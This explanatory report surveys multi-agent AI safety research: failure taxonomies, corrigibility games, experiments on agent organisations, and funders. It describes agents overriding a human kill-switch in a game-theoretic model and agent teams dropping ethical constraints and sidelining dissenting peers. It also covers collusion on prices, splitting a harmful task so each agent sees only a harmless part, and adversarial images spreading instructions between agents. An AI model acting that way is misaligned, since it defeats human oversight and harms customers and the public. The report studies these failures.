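# Multi-agent AI safety: research programmes, system-level evaluations and funding

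## Agents, principals and risks that belong to a group

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that can arise when AI agents interact, especially agents that work for different people or organisations. Most AI safety research has dealt with single systems and whether they follow instructions, resist misuse and can be corrected by people. But several agents can together exhaust a shared resource, push up prices or spread an error, even when an inspection of any one of them would find little wrong.

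An agent is an AI model with tools, memory and a goal, which acts over many steps without a person approving each one. The tools might be a web browser, a payment account or a programming environment. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the language model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, the result comes back as new text, and the model plans again. Under the framework's definition, a program without such a loop is not an agent. Two copies of the same model running side by side with separate memories are two agents.

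A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. One firm can contain several principals, since departments with separate budgets may want different things. In this report, words such as "negotiate" and "lie" describe patterns in an agent's behaviour, without implying understanding or intent.

### One purchase, three arrangements

Suppose the owner of a café needs coffee beans. In the simplest arrangement, she has one shopping agent. She tells it what she wants, and it searches suppliers' websites, compares prices, fills in an order form and pays with her card. If the wrong beans arrive, she can read the full record in a single log and cut off the agent's access to the card. The supplier will hold her responsible for payment. She may have a complaint against the company that built the agent, but it should be fairly easy to work out what happened.

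Suppose she uses a team of agents instead. An orchestrator (an agent that divides a task and hands out the parts) sends one sub-agent to compare prices, another to check the storeroom and a third to place the order. They all work for her, so she can still stop them, and she still answers for the purchase. But it is harder for her to see how the purchase is made. If the orchestrator writes "18 bags from the usual supplier" without giving the size of the bag, and the ordering agent picks the size that most customers buy, she may get the wrong size even though each message looks reasonable on its own.

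Reid and colleagues give a similar case, in which an office chatbot passes a contractor's travel request to a booking agent as free text. The booking agent treats the contractor as an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. They propose using a form with named fields, where an empty field halts the booking until somebody fills it. The form deals with missing details but does less about two other problems they describe: the record of a team's work is scattered across its members, and a team of agents can act faster than any person can review.

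In the third arrangement the sellers have agents too. Through an online marketplace, the café owner's agent sends a coffee roaster's agent an order that reads "coffee, quantity 18, delivery 03-07-2026". Reid and colleagues use this order to show how even a shared form can fail. The café owner's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the roaster's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Neither log shows an error. The owner can stop her own agent, but she cannot read the roaster's log or stop the roaster's agent, and by then the roaster may have shipped the goods. To undo the order she needs the roaster's goodwill, a contract or a court. Each principal answers for one agent, and both agents may have done nothing their principals would call a mistake.

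This is a multi-principal system, a set of interacting agents that answer to different principals, so no single party controls them all. The café owner's exposure depends on the rules she and the roaster share. In a marketplace with common terms, the operator can keep a log that neither side can secretly alter, suspend an agent, or impose a cooling-off period before a deal becomes final. On the open internet, nobody has those powers by default. A firm can also become part of a multi-principal system without deciding to. This happens to a supplier that built its sales chatbot for human customers as soon as one customer sends an agent to talk to it.

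### Three failure modes and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation technical report that helped to form the field, sets out the taxonomy that later work builds on. It sorts failures by the agents' incentives, based on whether cooperation between the agents is desirable and, if it is, how far their objectives coincide.

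Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together well. To illustrate it, Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The researchers deliberately trained the models on conflicting conventions, and the models are old, so the result demonstrates a mechanism but does not indicate how often it would occur on a road.

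Conflict is harm that arises because agents pursue incompatible goals. The taxonomy defines it broadly. Where interests partly overlap, it covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one party without being worse for another (any outcome off the Pareto frontier). Examples include war, an overfished lake and, hypothetically, a town where every diner's AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant and later cancels most of the reservations. The taxonomy excludes purely opposed objectives because the parties cannot gain from cooperating when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

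Collusion is cooperation among agents that harms others or defeats a rule meant to keep them independent. Several roasters' agents might each learn that rivals match a price cut and follow a price rise. Prices would then settle above the competitive level even though the agents never exchanged messages. The best-known evidence is a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 version, report that margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed. Reid and colleagues, citing the 2024 journal version, give roughly 36 per cent for markets of two or three. However, Assad and colleagues inferred collusion from the margins, and the algorithms were not language models.

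Of the three modes, Hammond and colleagues expect only miscoordination to fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion stem from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may make the outcome worse. Firms also usually profit when their agents collude, so they have little reason to look for collusion, even though they are best placed to notice it.

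The taxonomy also lists seven risk factors that underlie the failure modes. These are conditions that can lead to failure largely regardless of the agents' incentives. The examples below all come from Hammond and colleagues.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information asymmetries | One agent has information that bears on a joint action and another lacks it. | A trading agent whose training rewarded profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the market. |
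| Network effects | Small changes in the agents, or in the links between them, change how the whole network behaves. | GPT-3.5 rewrote 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. Its accuracy on questions about them fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 by the eighth rewrite. |
| Selection pressures | Training, and people's choices about which agents to keep, favour unwanted traits. | Developers who keep whichever agent does best relative to its rivals may end up with aggressive or spiteful ones. |
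| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops. | In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook. |
| Commitment and trust | Agents that cannot make believable promises forgo joint gains; agents that can make them can also make believable threats. | The Soviet Perimeter system promised automatic nuclear retaliation if the leadership was incapacitated, and left little chance of calling it off. |
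| Emergent agency | A group has goals or capabilities that none of its members has. | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous compounds. |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new kinds of attack and vulnerability. | In a network of up to a million agents, a single adversarial image could set off instructions that spread from agent to agent. |

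Some of these examples are much stronger evidence than others. The textbook bots and Perimeter are historical cases, but neither involved anything like a modern agent. The rewritten articles and the infectious image come from experiments. The entries for selection pressures and emergent agency are arguments about what might happen, and Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary that accompanied the taxonomy in February 2025, acknowledged that most of the dynamics it listed had not yet emerged. The factors can also interact. A gap in information may start a conflict, a feedback loop may escalate it, and a lack of trust may prolong it.

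### Whose behaviour a test measures

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way when it is free to do otherwise. The roaster's agent may be able to invent a rival bidder but never do so. To establish a capability, a tester can coax the model as much as she likes, and one success can be enough. To measure a propensity, she has to give the agent a real choice and count what it does over many runs. A run is one complete execution of a multi-agent test. Repetition is especially important when testing groups, because the same starting state does not always lead to the same outcome.

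Hammond and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between capabilities and "dispositions", and cite an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024). Populations of agents played a repeated game in which each agent gained by being selfish, although all did better if everyone cooperated. Later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents built on a Claude model cooperated at rates of about 80 to 90 per cent throughout. Those built on GPT-4 began at around 70 per cent and declined, while those built on Gemini often fell below 60. Hammond and colleagues attribute the gap to disposition because the models started with similar capabilities. The models are long out of date and the figures are weak evidence about their successors, but the experiment shows why a capability score is a poor guide to conduct.

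Developers publish results of both kinds in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and describes its capabilities and safety tests. This format cannot fully describe the behaviour of groups. Hammond and colleagues point out that the closely related "model card" describes a single system as it stood before release, whereas deployed agents may keep adapting to one another.

A test can report an individual-level outcome, which is visible in one agent's conduct, such as lying, refusing or deleting a file, or a system-level outcome, which arises from the interaction, such as the price at which a market settles or how far an error spreads. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) note that good behaviour by the components does not always produce a good effect for the whole, nor does bad behaviour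 always produce a bad one. They conclude that one has to judge the whole against its purpose. In the café's case the purpose was 18 bags of coffee in March, and reviewing either agent's messages would not have revealed that the purchase had failed.

It is less clear whether a risk is multi-agent when one agent deceives another. Suppose the roaster's agent falsely tells the café's agent that another buyer is about to take the last 18 bags. Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and the roaster's agent could have told the same lie to the café owner herself. A tester could use a scripted customer to measure its tendency to lie. Yet they also list deception between agents as an example of information asymmetry and note that differences in model size and training data may make some agents better at deceiving others. The effect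 of the lie therefore depends on both agents, since the café's agent may overpay if it cannot check the roaster's stock but loses nothing if it does check.

A test is probably best classified by the outcome it measures, regardless of how many agents take part, so it counts as a system-level evaluation only if that outcome belongs to the group. How often the roaster's agent lies is an individual-level outcome. The overpayment is a system-level outcome, though the system is very small. A clearer example would be a rise in bean prices across the market after the café's agent passes the false report to other buyers' agents, because a study of the roaster's agent alone could not measure that rise.

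### Two older neighbours

The field of cooperative AI studies how to build AI systems that help people and agents solve problems of cooperation. Multi-agent safety borrows heavily from it but differs from it on collusion. Two pricing agents that work out how to coordinate have shown the skill that a cooperation researcher might hope for, but they use it at customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues also say that they focus on the mechanisms by which things go wrong, whereas earlier agendas in cooperative AI focused on the abilities needed to put them right.

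Engineers were building multi-agent systems decades before language models existed. According to Hammond and colleagues, most of this work until recently dealt with either pure cooperation or pure competition, and both make design easier. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so an engineer can optimise a player without knowing its opponent. When one designer builds a whole team, they can choose every member's objective and learning rule.

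The café and the roaster fit neither pattern, because their interests partly overlap, many different deals would suit both, and no common designer controls them both. Some familiar guarantees also no longer hold. Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, reaches the best policy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone, but it can cycle without settling when several agents with partly diverging interests learn together. A safeguard that works only if every agent uses the same learning algorithm, or only if an engineer can rewrite the agents' objectives, is unlikely to help when rival firms build the agents independently.

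## Whether safe agents make a safe group

A group of agents can cause harm even when each agent is harmless on its own. Suppose an online service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and a shopping agent sends it 30. A tester who examines that agent alone will correctly call it harmless. The service can also handle 33 copies of the agent, which send 990 requests a second, but 40 copies send 1,200 and make it fail for everybody, even though each copy behaves exactly as the first did. To predict this failure, the tester would need to know how many agents will use the service, which she can't learn by inspecting one.

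The case for studying groups of agents separately generalises from examples like this one:

1. Developers' safety tests mostly certify single models.
2. Some safety properties are not compositional, so a group can lack a property that each of its members has.
3. Deployed agents will interact with one another.
4. Tests of single models therefore leave some risks unmeasured.

The first premise is the easiest to check, because developers publish their system cards. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the only multi-agent tests in those cards are a competitive business simulation called Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which has an interest in the answer, and developers may run tests they do not publish.

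The second premise needs a definition. Let P be a property that makes sense both for one agent and for a group. P is compositional over a class of groups if, for every group G in the class with members a₁, …, aₙ,

P(a₁) and P(a₂) and … and P(aₙ) together imply P(G).

In the opening example, P is "sends no more than 1,000 requests a second". Each of the forty agents satisfies P but the group does not, so P is not compositional. "Makes no payments" is compositional, because a group makes no payments if none of its members does. Whether P carries over to the group also depends on which groups are considered. If every agent sends exactly 30 requests a second, P holds for any group of up to 33 agents. An engineer can also guarantee P for a group of n agents by limiting each to 1,000/n requests a second, provided that somebody knows n and can enforce the limit.

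Agents that would each refuse a harmful task can still carry it out as a group, because the task can be divided so that each agent sees only a harmless part. Anderson says this happened when the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

One counterexample is enough to show that a property is not compositional, but it doesn't show how often groups fail. A property could fail in a contrived group and hold in nearly every group that anyone builds. The second premise is therefore quite easy to establish, and most of the disagreement is about how common and how serious the failures are.

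The third premise is partly a forecast. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, acknowledges in its 2026 call for proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, that most current cases are teams of agents under a single principal, but says that systems with several principals are beginning to emerge. The conclusion does not imply that single-model tests are useless, or that the risks they miss are large.

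### Agents that defer alone and not together

The most careful proof of such a failure concerns corrigibility. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible AI system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In particular, a corrigible system does not resist attempts to shut it down.

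*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) had already given a reason to expect this from a single agent. In the game, an agent can take an action, wait for a person to approve or block it, or switch itself off. The agent wants what the person wants but is unsure whether the action is good, which gives it a reason to defer. Suppose a marketing agent thinks a campaign has a 60 per cent chance of earning £10,000 and a 40 per cent chance of losing £10,000. Launching it is worth £2,000 on average, and scrapping it is worth nothing. If the manager knows which will happen and always decides correctly, asking her is worth £6,000 on average, because she will block the campaign whenever it would lose money.

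Real managers make mistakes, which makes asking them less attractive. In the standard model, the manager approves an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)). She is almost always right when β is close to zero and chooses almost at random when β is very large. If the agent's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it waits for her decision exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). With σ and β both equal to 1, it waits for any μ between −0.5 and 0.5. Above 0.5, it launches the campaign without asking, because it expects to lose more from the manager's errors than it would gain from her knowledge. Below −0.5, it scraps the campaign.

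Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, add a second agent. They call an agent individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, it weakly prefers waiting to both acting and switching off. They define corrigibility for a group using Nash equilibria, which are combinations of choices in which no agent could do better by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and each agent weakly prefers to wait in every equilibrium.

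Their analysis assumes that:

- two agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate;
- one human oversees both, knows the true payoffs, and sometimes errs;
- the agents and the human all receive the same payoff in the end, but the agents may disagree about what it will be;
- each agent knows what the other believes, and neither revises its own beliefs;
- the payoff when both agents act is some function of what each action would have earned alone.

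In the main example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager oversees both. An agent can launch its campaign (overriding the manager's kill-switch), ask her, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign, with a mean of 0.48, and pessimistic about the other, with a mean of −0.48. The variances and β are all 1. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

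| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks | Second agent scraps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible on its own, since it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching when the other campaign is off. But if both plan to ask, the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead. The second agent then expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Neither can then gain by switching back to asking, and both launching is the game's only pure equilibrium. By their own estimates, both agents are worse off, with expected payoffs of −0.10 and 0.10 instead of the 0.39 and 0.40 they expected from asking together.

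This is because asking gives the manager the extra option of running only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. She is fallible, so she might choose that option even when it is wrong. The agent rules it out by launching its own campaign. Agrawal and colleagues show that asking is always at least as good as launching in an idealised case with no uncertainty and a manager who never errs.

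The proof uses an agent's marginal contribution, which is the joint payoff minus what the other agent's action would earn alone. An agent whose partner is going to act waits exactly when a lone agent would wait if its action had that contribution as its payoff. If payoffs add, the first agent's contribution is (u₁ + u₂) − u₂ = u₁, which doesn't depend on the other agent. In that case, individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group, however many there are.

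With the shared budget, the first agent's contribution is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Its variance is 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting to 0.16, and its mean is 0.384, well above that limit. The failure also occurs when each agent's mean belief about itself is lower than 0.48. If each agent is as pessimistic about its rival as it is optimistic about itself, the same formula shows that both launching is an equilibrium for any mean above 0.3, although each agent alone would still ask at any mean up to 0.5.

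Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case a knife-edge. If two campaigns earn a fixed bonus of 0.15 when they run together, an agent with a mean of 0.4 behaves as though its mean were 0.55, and stops asking once the other campaign has launched. The theorem proves only that such cases exist. They also report the failure under several other ways of combining payoffs, but defer those plots to a longer version of the paper.

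Their definition is demanding because a single bad equilibrium makes a group incorrigible, even if a good one also exists. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents, which each receive a payoff of 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act immediately. Both outcomes are equilibria. If the agents could communicate, they might agree to wait, and agents with a common goal would seem to have good reason to communicate. The researchers leave communication to future work and warn that agents might use it to misrepresent themselves. Their result shows one way deference could break down, but it does not estimate how often language-model agents would behave like this.

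### Organisations that behave worse than their members

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, compares how a single agent and a team of agents built on the same model handle the same work. The team members had different roles and a common goal. Twelve tasks put a business goal in tension with ethics.

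Ten of the tasks were consulting assignments, each based on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to make its consumer lending more profitable and notes that lower-income households and some minority communities bring in the most revenue, through late fees and refinancing. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a discriminatory lending case.) In the group version, agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and an agent playing a communications director wrote the final proposal. The lone agent was given the same list of roles and told to simulate their deliberations, so that role-play alone would not explain a difference. Seven models from different providers then scored each proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude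 models, so the score measures how closely a proposal follows one developer's standard.

With Claude Opus 4.1, lone agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisations, nearly half the width of the scale, but lower on business value. The ethics gap was partly due to refusals, which earned a perfect ethics score and were more common among lone agents. Excluding refusals, the gap was 2.27 points. On the bank assignment, one lone agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer products, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. One organisation proposed finding customers through postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping documents ready to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

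Model graders might give proposals higher scores just for cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. The raters did not know which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the organisations' proposals averaged 0.38 and the lone agents' averaged 0.72. This check is useful, but the raters were crowdworkers and only one person rated each proposal.

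The two software tasks needed no graders because the researchers could run the finished code. One task was to build a news recommender using a dataset in which false stories attracted more views. In one run, 20 per cent of the lone agent's top 50 articles were misinformation, compared with 88 per cent of the organisation's. One member of the organisation had promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, but another had written code that ranked articles higher if they had a high misinformation score. This looks more like a mistake than a decision to put profit first, and Shen and colleagues accept that capability failures can cause alignment failures. The other task was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. The organisations found the cheapest policies, but these also missed the most cases.

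The transcripts suggest that dividing the work was a large part of the problem. A lone agent saw the whole assignment and consistently reasoned about ethics. In an organisation, an agent with a broad role might raise a concern, but one asked only for financial projections usually produced them without comment. The researchers also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on structure.

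The ethics penalty for working as an organisation depended heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the penalty, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at about 0.142, although lone agents and organisations both scored better than before. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large penalties. GPT-4.1 showed no consistent penalty, partly because its lone agents already scored poorly on ethics. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organisations were often worse at the business task as well.

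These models are all old, so the results are a poor guide to current ones. But the results show that a model that behaves well on a whole task alone may not do so in a team of its copies, and that a tester cannot predict from the lone agent's score whether it will.

### Better agents or a single overseer

One could object that the agents in these studies were never fully aligned. An agent that really shared its principal's aims would consider its peers, send fewer requests to a busy service, and speak up when a colleague dropped an ethical constraint. The Opus 4.5 results give this objection some support, since a newer model almost closed the gap in two of three settings without changing the organisation.

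But the marketing agents already take each other into account. They receive the same payoffs as the manager, and each launches partly because of what it expects the other to do. Their problems come from conflicting beliefs and a fallible manager, which better aims would not fix.

The marketing agents ask permission only when doing so serves their goals, so a designer might do better to make deference an aim in itself. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five separate objectives in strict order of priority, ranks deference to people above the task, and proves a guarantee that extends to any new agents the original agent creates. Such an agent would probably ask the manager for permission regardless of what it believed about the rival campaign. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*,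 also work out what an agent would have to believe about the game and about human rationality to stay corrigible when facing an adversary. So a group can be corrigible under the right conditions, and work on single agents may help to create those conditions.

This helps much less when agents have different principals. The café's agent and the roaster's agent from the previous section could each be perfectly aligned with its own principal and still aim for different prices, and in experiments agents with conflicting goals have even sabotaged one another. One could define a fully aligned agent as one that behaves well towards everybody in every group. That would make the objection true by definition, but a developer could only find out whether an agent met the definition by testing it among other agents.

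A second proposal is to put one overseer in charge of all the agents. The marketing example already has an overseer, but the agents can override her switch. If they could not, she could stop both campaigns. She could also give each campaign its own budget. The total payoff would then be the sum of the campaigns' separate payoffs, and agents that are corrigible individually would again be corrigible as a group. Agrawal and colleagues suggest similar design choices, including rewards that penalize each agent for losses it causes the other.

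The proposal is therefore a good one within a single company, and it covers most current systems because most have one principal. The company would still need to test the whole system. Every organisation that Shen and colleagues built worked on one assignment for one client, and this common control did not stop members from dropping the ethical constraint.

When agents belong to different companies, there may be nobody to oversee them. Schmidt Sciences refuses to fund solutions that need a privileged overseer, arguing that they do not apply to systems with several principals. That goes slightly too far, because a marketplace operator like the one in the café example can oversee agents with different principals, at least while they trade there.

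### Whether agents check one another

A group can also be safer than its members. Companies have auditors and second signatures because one person will sometimes catch another's mistake, and the definition of a compositional property allows the same for agents. If each reviewer misses one fault in ten, two reviewers whose errors are independent will both miss only one in a hundred. But if they are copies of one model and miss the same faults, one in ten will still get through. Anderson therefore recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agent it watches, ideally from a different family.

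Shen and colleagues found that agents' checks on one another often failed for social reasons as well. In the consultancies, agents that were focused on their own tasks ignored emails raising ethical concerns and later left the senders off the mailing list. They treated agents that refused to take part the same way, so the final proposal came from the willing agents. Some agents saw a problem but only added a caveat, leaving the plan unchanged. Adding even a few agents instructed to ignore ethics lowered the score of an otherwise well-behaved organisation.

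The software teams had a formal approval step, which also did little to help. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work. In one news run, an agent asked a second agent to approve a method that maximised misinformation. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the request without mentioning the difference. Agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (described in a later section) cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue.

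These failures are evidence against the idea that agents working together will start reviewing one another's work on their own. They are weaker evidence against a purpose-built reviewer that uses a different model, sees the whole task and can stop the work. Shen and colleagues name monitor agents as something to study. Agents in groups also behave safely in some cases. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts and unrestricted command-line access, and let twenty researchers interact with them for two weeks, some helpfully and some with hostile intent. The team recorded ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. The objection still holds as a claim about what a designer could achieve, but a developer who relies on agents checking one another has to measure whether this works in the system it is going to deploy.

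### The case for a separate field

The remaining objection is that none of this is new. Forty agents overloading a service is a problem for network engineers, who limit how many requests each client can send. Two marketing agents pre-empting each other is a standard problem in game theory. Shen and colleagues compare their organisations to human ones in which information does not reach the right people, and note that social psychologists have long studied the diffusion of responsibility. Security specialists and economists might reasonably ask why they need a new field to study these problems.

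They are right about where many of the ideas come from, and an old remedy will sometimes be enough. Schmidt Sciences expects market forces to solve some of the problems, and asks for work on the rest. It also argues that agents differ from people in ways that matter for the remedies, because an operator can copy, modify, simulate, inspect or delete them. A reputation system, for example, depends on each participant keeping one identity. People have trouble changing theirs, but an operator can delete an agent with a bad record and start a fresh copy under a new name. Copies also tend to fail together, so a hundred copies of one model are more likely than a hundred loan officers to all make the same mistake in the same week. Some of the differences help, because an inspector with access to an agent's code may be able to verify a promise in a way that nobody can with a person.

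Whether this justifies a separate field, or a subfield of security that includes some economists, depends partly on how universities and funders divide up work. The argument at the start of this section does not depend on the answer, because a single-model test would miss price-fixing between two shopping agents whether a safety researcher or a competition economist ran it. The argument would be weaker if existing specialists were already testing groups of current agents, with their tools and memories, and giving developers the results before release. On Anderson's reading, the system cards contain very little evidence of this so far.

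## How multi-agent safety became a research programme

Researchers wrote about groups of interacting programs for decades before there was funding to make such groups safe. In June 2026, several funders announced a joint $10 million research call, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* listed the earlier work behind it. The list begins with Marvin Minsky's 1986 description of the mind as a society of simple parts, followed by Bernardo Huberman's 1988 work on networks of computers and a 1995 survey of software agents by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings. The first safety work it lists is a 2018 paper by David Manheim on how systems that each pursue a target can go wrong when they interact.

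Some later work is closer to the present field. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many limited AI services working together than from one all-purpose agent. In *ARCHES* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger sorted safety problems by how many people and how many AI systems each involved, which made problems with many people and many systems a distinct topic. That year, Allan Dafoe and colleagues proposed cooperative AI as a field of research, and Jesse Clifton wrote a research agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems.

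This history was written by people who are part of it. Dafoe, Clifton and Gillian Hadfield, who also appears on the list, are trustees of the Foundation, and Vincent Conitzer, who is listed too, advises it. A competition economist would probably have drawn up a different list.

The funders also name three recent documents that inspired the call: the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, a paper from Google DeepMind, and a programme thesis from a British research agency. All three deal with large populations of agents with different owners, but they differ a good deal on what to build.

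### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation is the closest the field has to a central institution. Dafoe and his co-authors announced it in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021, with a $15 million commitment from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit focused on the quality of life of future generations. Later accounts credit the money to Macroscopic Ventures, which is the same organisation under a new name, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The Foundation's prospective trustees in 2021 included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Horvitz is still on the board, but the Foundation's more recent lists of trustees do not include Amodei.

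The Cooperative AI Foundation's first major grant helped set up a laboratory under Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University, which works on a version of game theory suited to advanced AI agents. The Foundation chooses projects by their importance, their tractability and whether others would do the work anyway. It also applies a test it calls differential progress, which means it tries to fund work that improves cooperation more than it improves skills useful for harm. This aim is sensible but hard to apply, because the same skill often serves both purposes. An agent that is good at working out what others want can use the skill to find a fair deal or to deceive them, and an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.

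The Cooperative AI Foundation puts a good part of its effort into fellowships and training. Its dated announcements include PhD fellows for 2025 and 2026, summer schools in both years, partnerships with two training programmes for early-career researchers, and a first African fellowship that ended in June 2026. It has also run a contest based on Concordia, Google DeepMind's software library for simulating groups of language-model agents.

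The Foundation began by asking how to make AI systems better at cooperating. The February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues put the harms first. By 2026, the Foundation doubted whether its original plan, to support improvements that would matter over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, still fitted. In the job advertisement *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), it wrote that advanced agents were arriving much sooner than it had expected, and that even its understanding of what "cooperative AI" means might have to change. It also sought a chief executive who could find a wider range of donors.

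On 8 September, Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker would become the Foundation's first chief executive in October. The Foundation had previously had only a managing director. Goebelbecker came from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI, where she had worked on strategy for two years while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds. She has spent most of her career building organisations and public programmes, so the board seems to have wanted somebody who could expand the Foundation. Hadfield, the board's chair, said as much in the announcement.

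### General intelligence assembled from parts

DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim of the three documents. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills and pass work to one another. Most safety methods assume instead that a developer will build AGI as one model and will be able to test it before release.

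They illustrate the idea with a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, and a third runs code to find trends. An orchestrator divides the work and writes the summary, so the group produces an analysis that no member could produce alone. The example shows clearly how agents can combine their abilities, but it does little to show that several agents are needed, because a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and a code interpreter could do the whole job.

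Their better argument is economic. The strongest model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms buy cheaper models that are good enough, and specialised models multiply. Shared communication standards then let these models find and delegate work to one another. Two such standards already exist: the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if that cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

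General capability might then emerge gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that is much better at matching tasks to agents. Tomašev and colleagues think it could even emerge without an orchestrator, since agents can buy skills from one another. It could happen without anyone intending it, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

The patchwork is hard to notice partly because its definition is loose. The paper's proposed sign is a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, over a broad enough range of subjects, but it does not specify how broad. The patchwork can also include people. A large company of people and software can already do nearly anything people do, so the paper adds that a network with people in it counts, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hire people only for narrow jobs.

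The hypothesis also depends on timing, and single models have improved quickly since the paper appeared. Tomašev and colleagues supported their claim that no single agent came close to general ability partly by noting that most models could only handle software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. Models do best at software, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis, but it makes it more likely that a single model will reach general ability before a patchwork does. Tomašev and colleagues anticipated this possibility and argued that their safeguards would still be needed, because several general systems would interact with one another and with weaker agents. That seems right,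 and it means that the case for the safeguards does not depend much on the patchwork hypothesis.

### A market with walls

The safeguards centre on an artificial market in which agents trade under rules set by a designer. The idea comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper by Tomašev and others, which classifies agent economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how easily goods, money and information cross their borders. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a designed market with controls on what crosses its borders, along with three further layers of defence. The layers are intended to have different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses.

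| Layer | Purpose | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market design | Shape what the group does through prices, limits and rules | Agents post a bond before risky work and forfeit it for malicious or negligent conduct; trading slows or halts when activity spikes |
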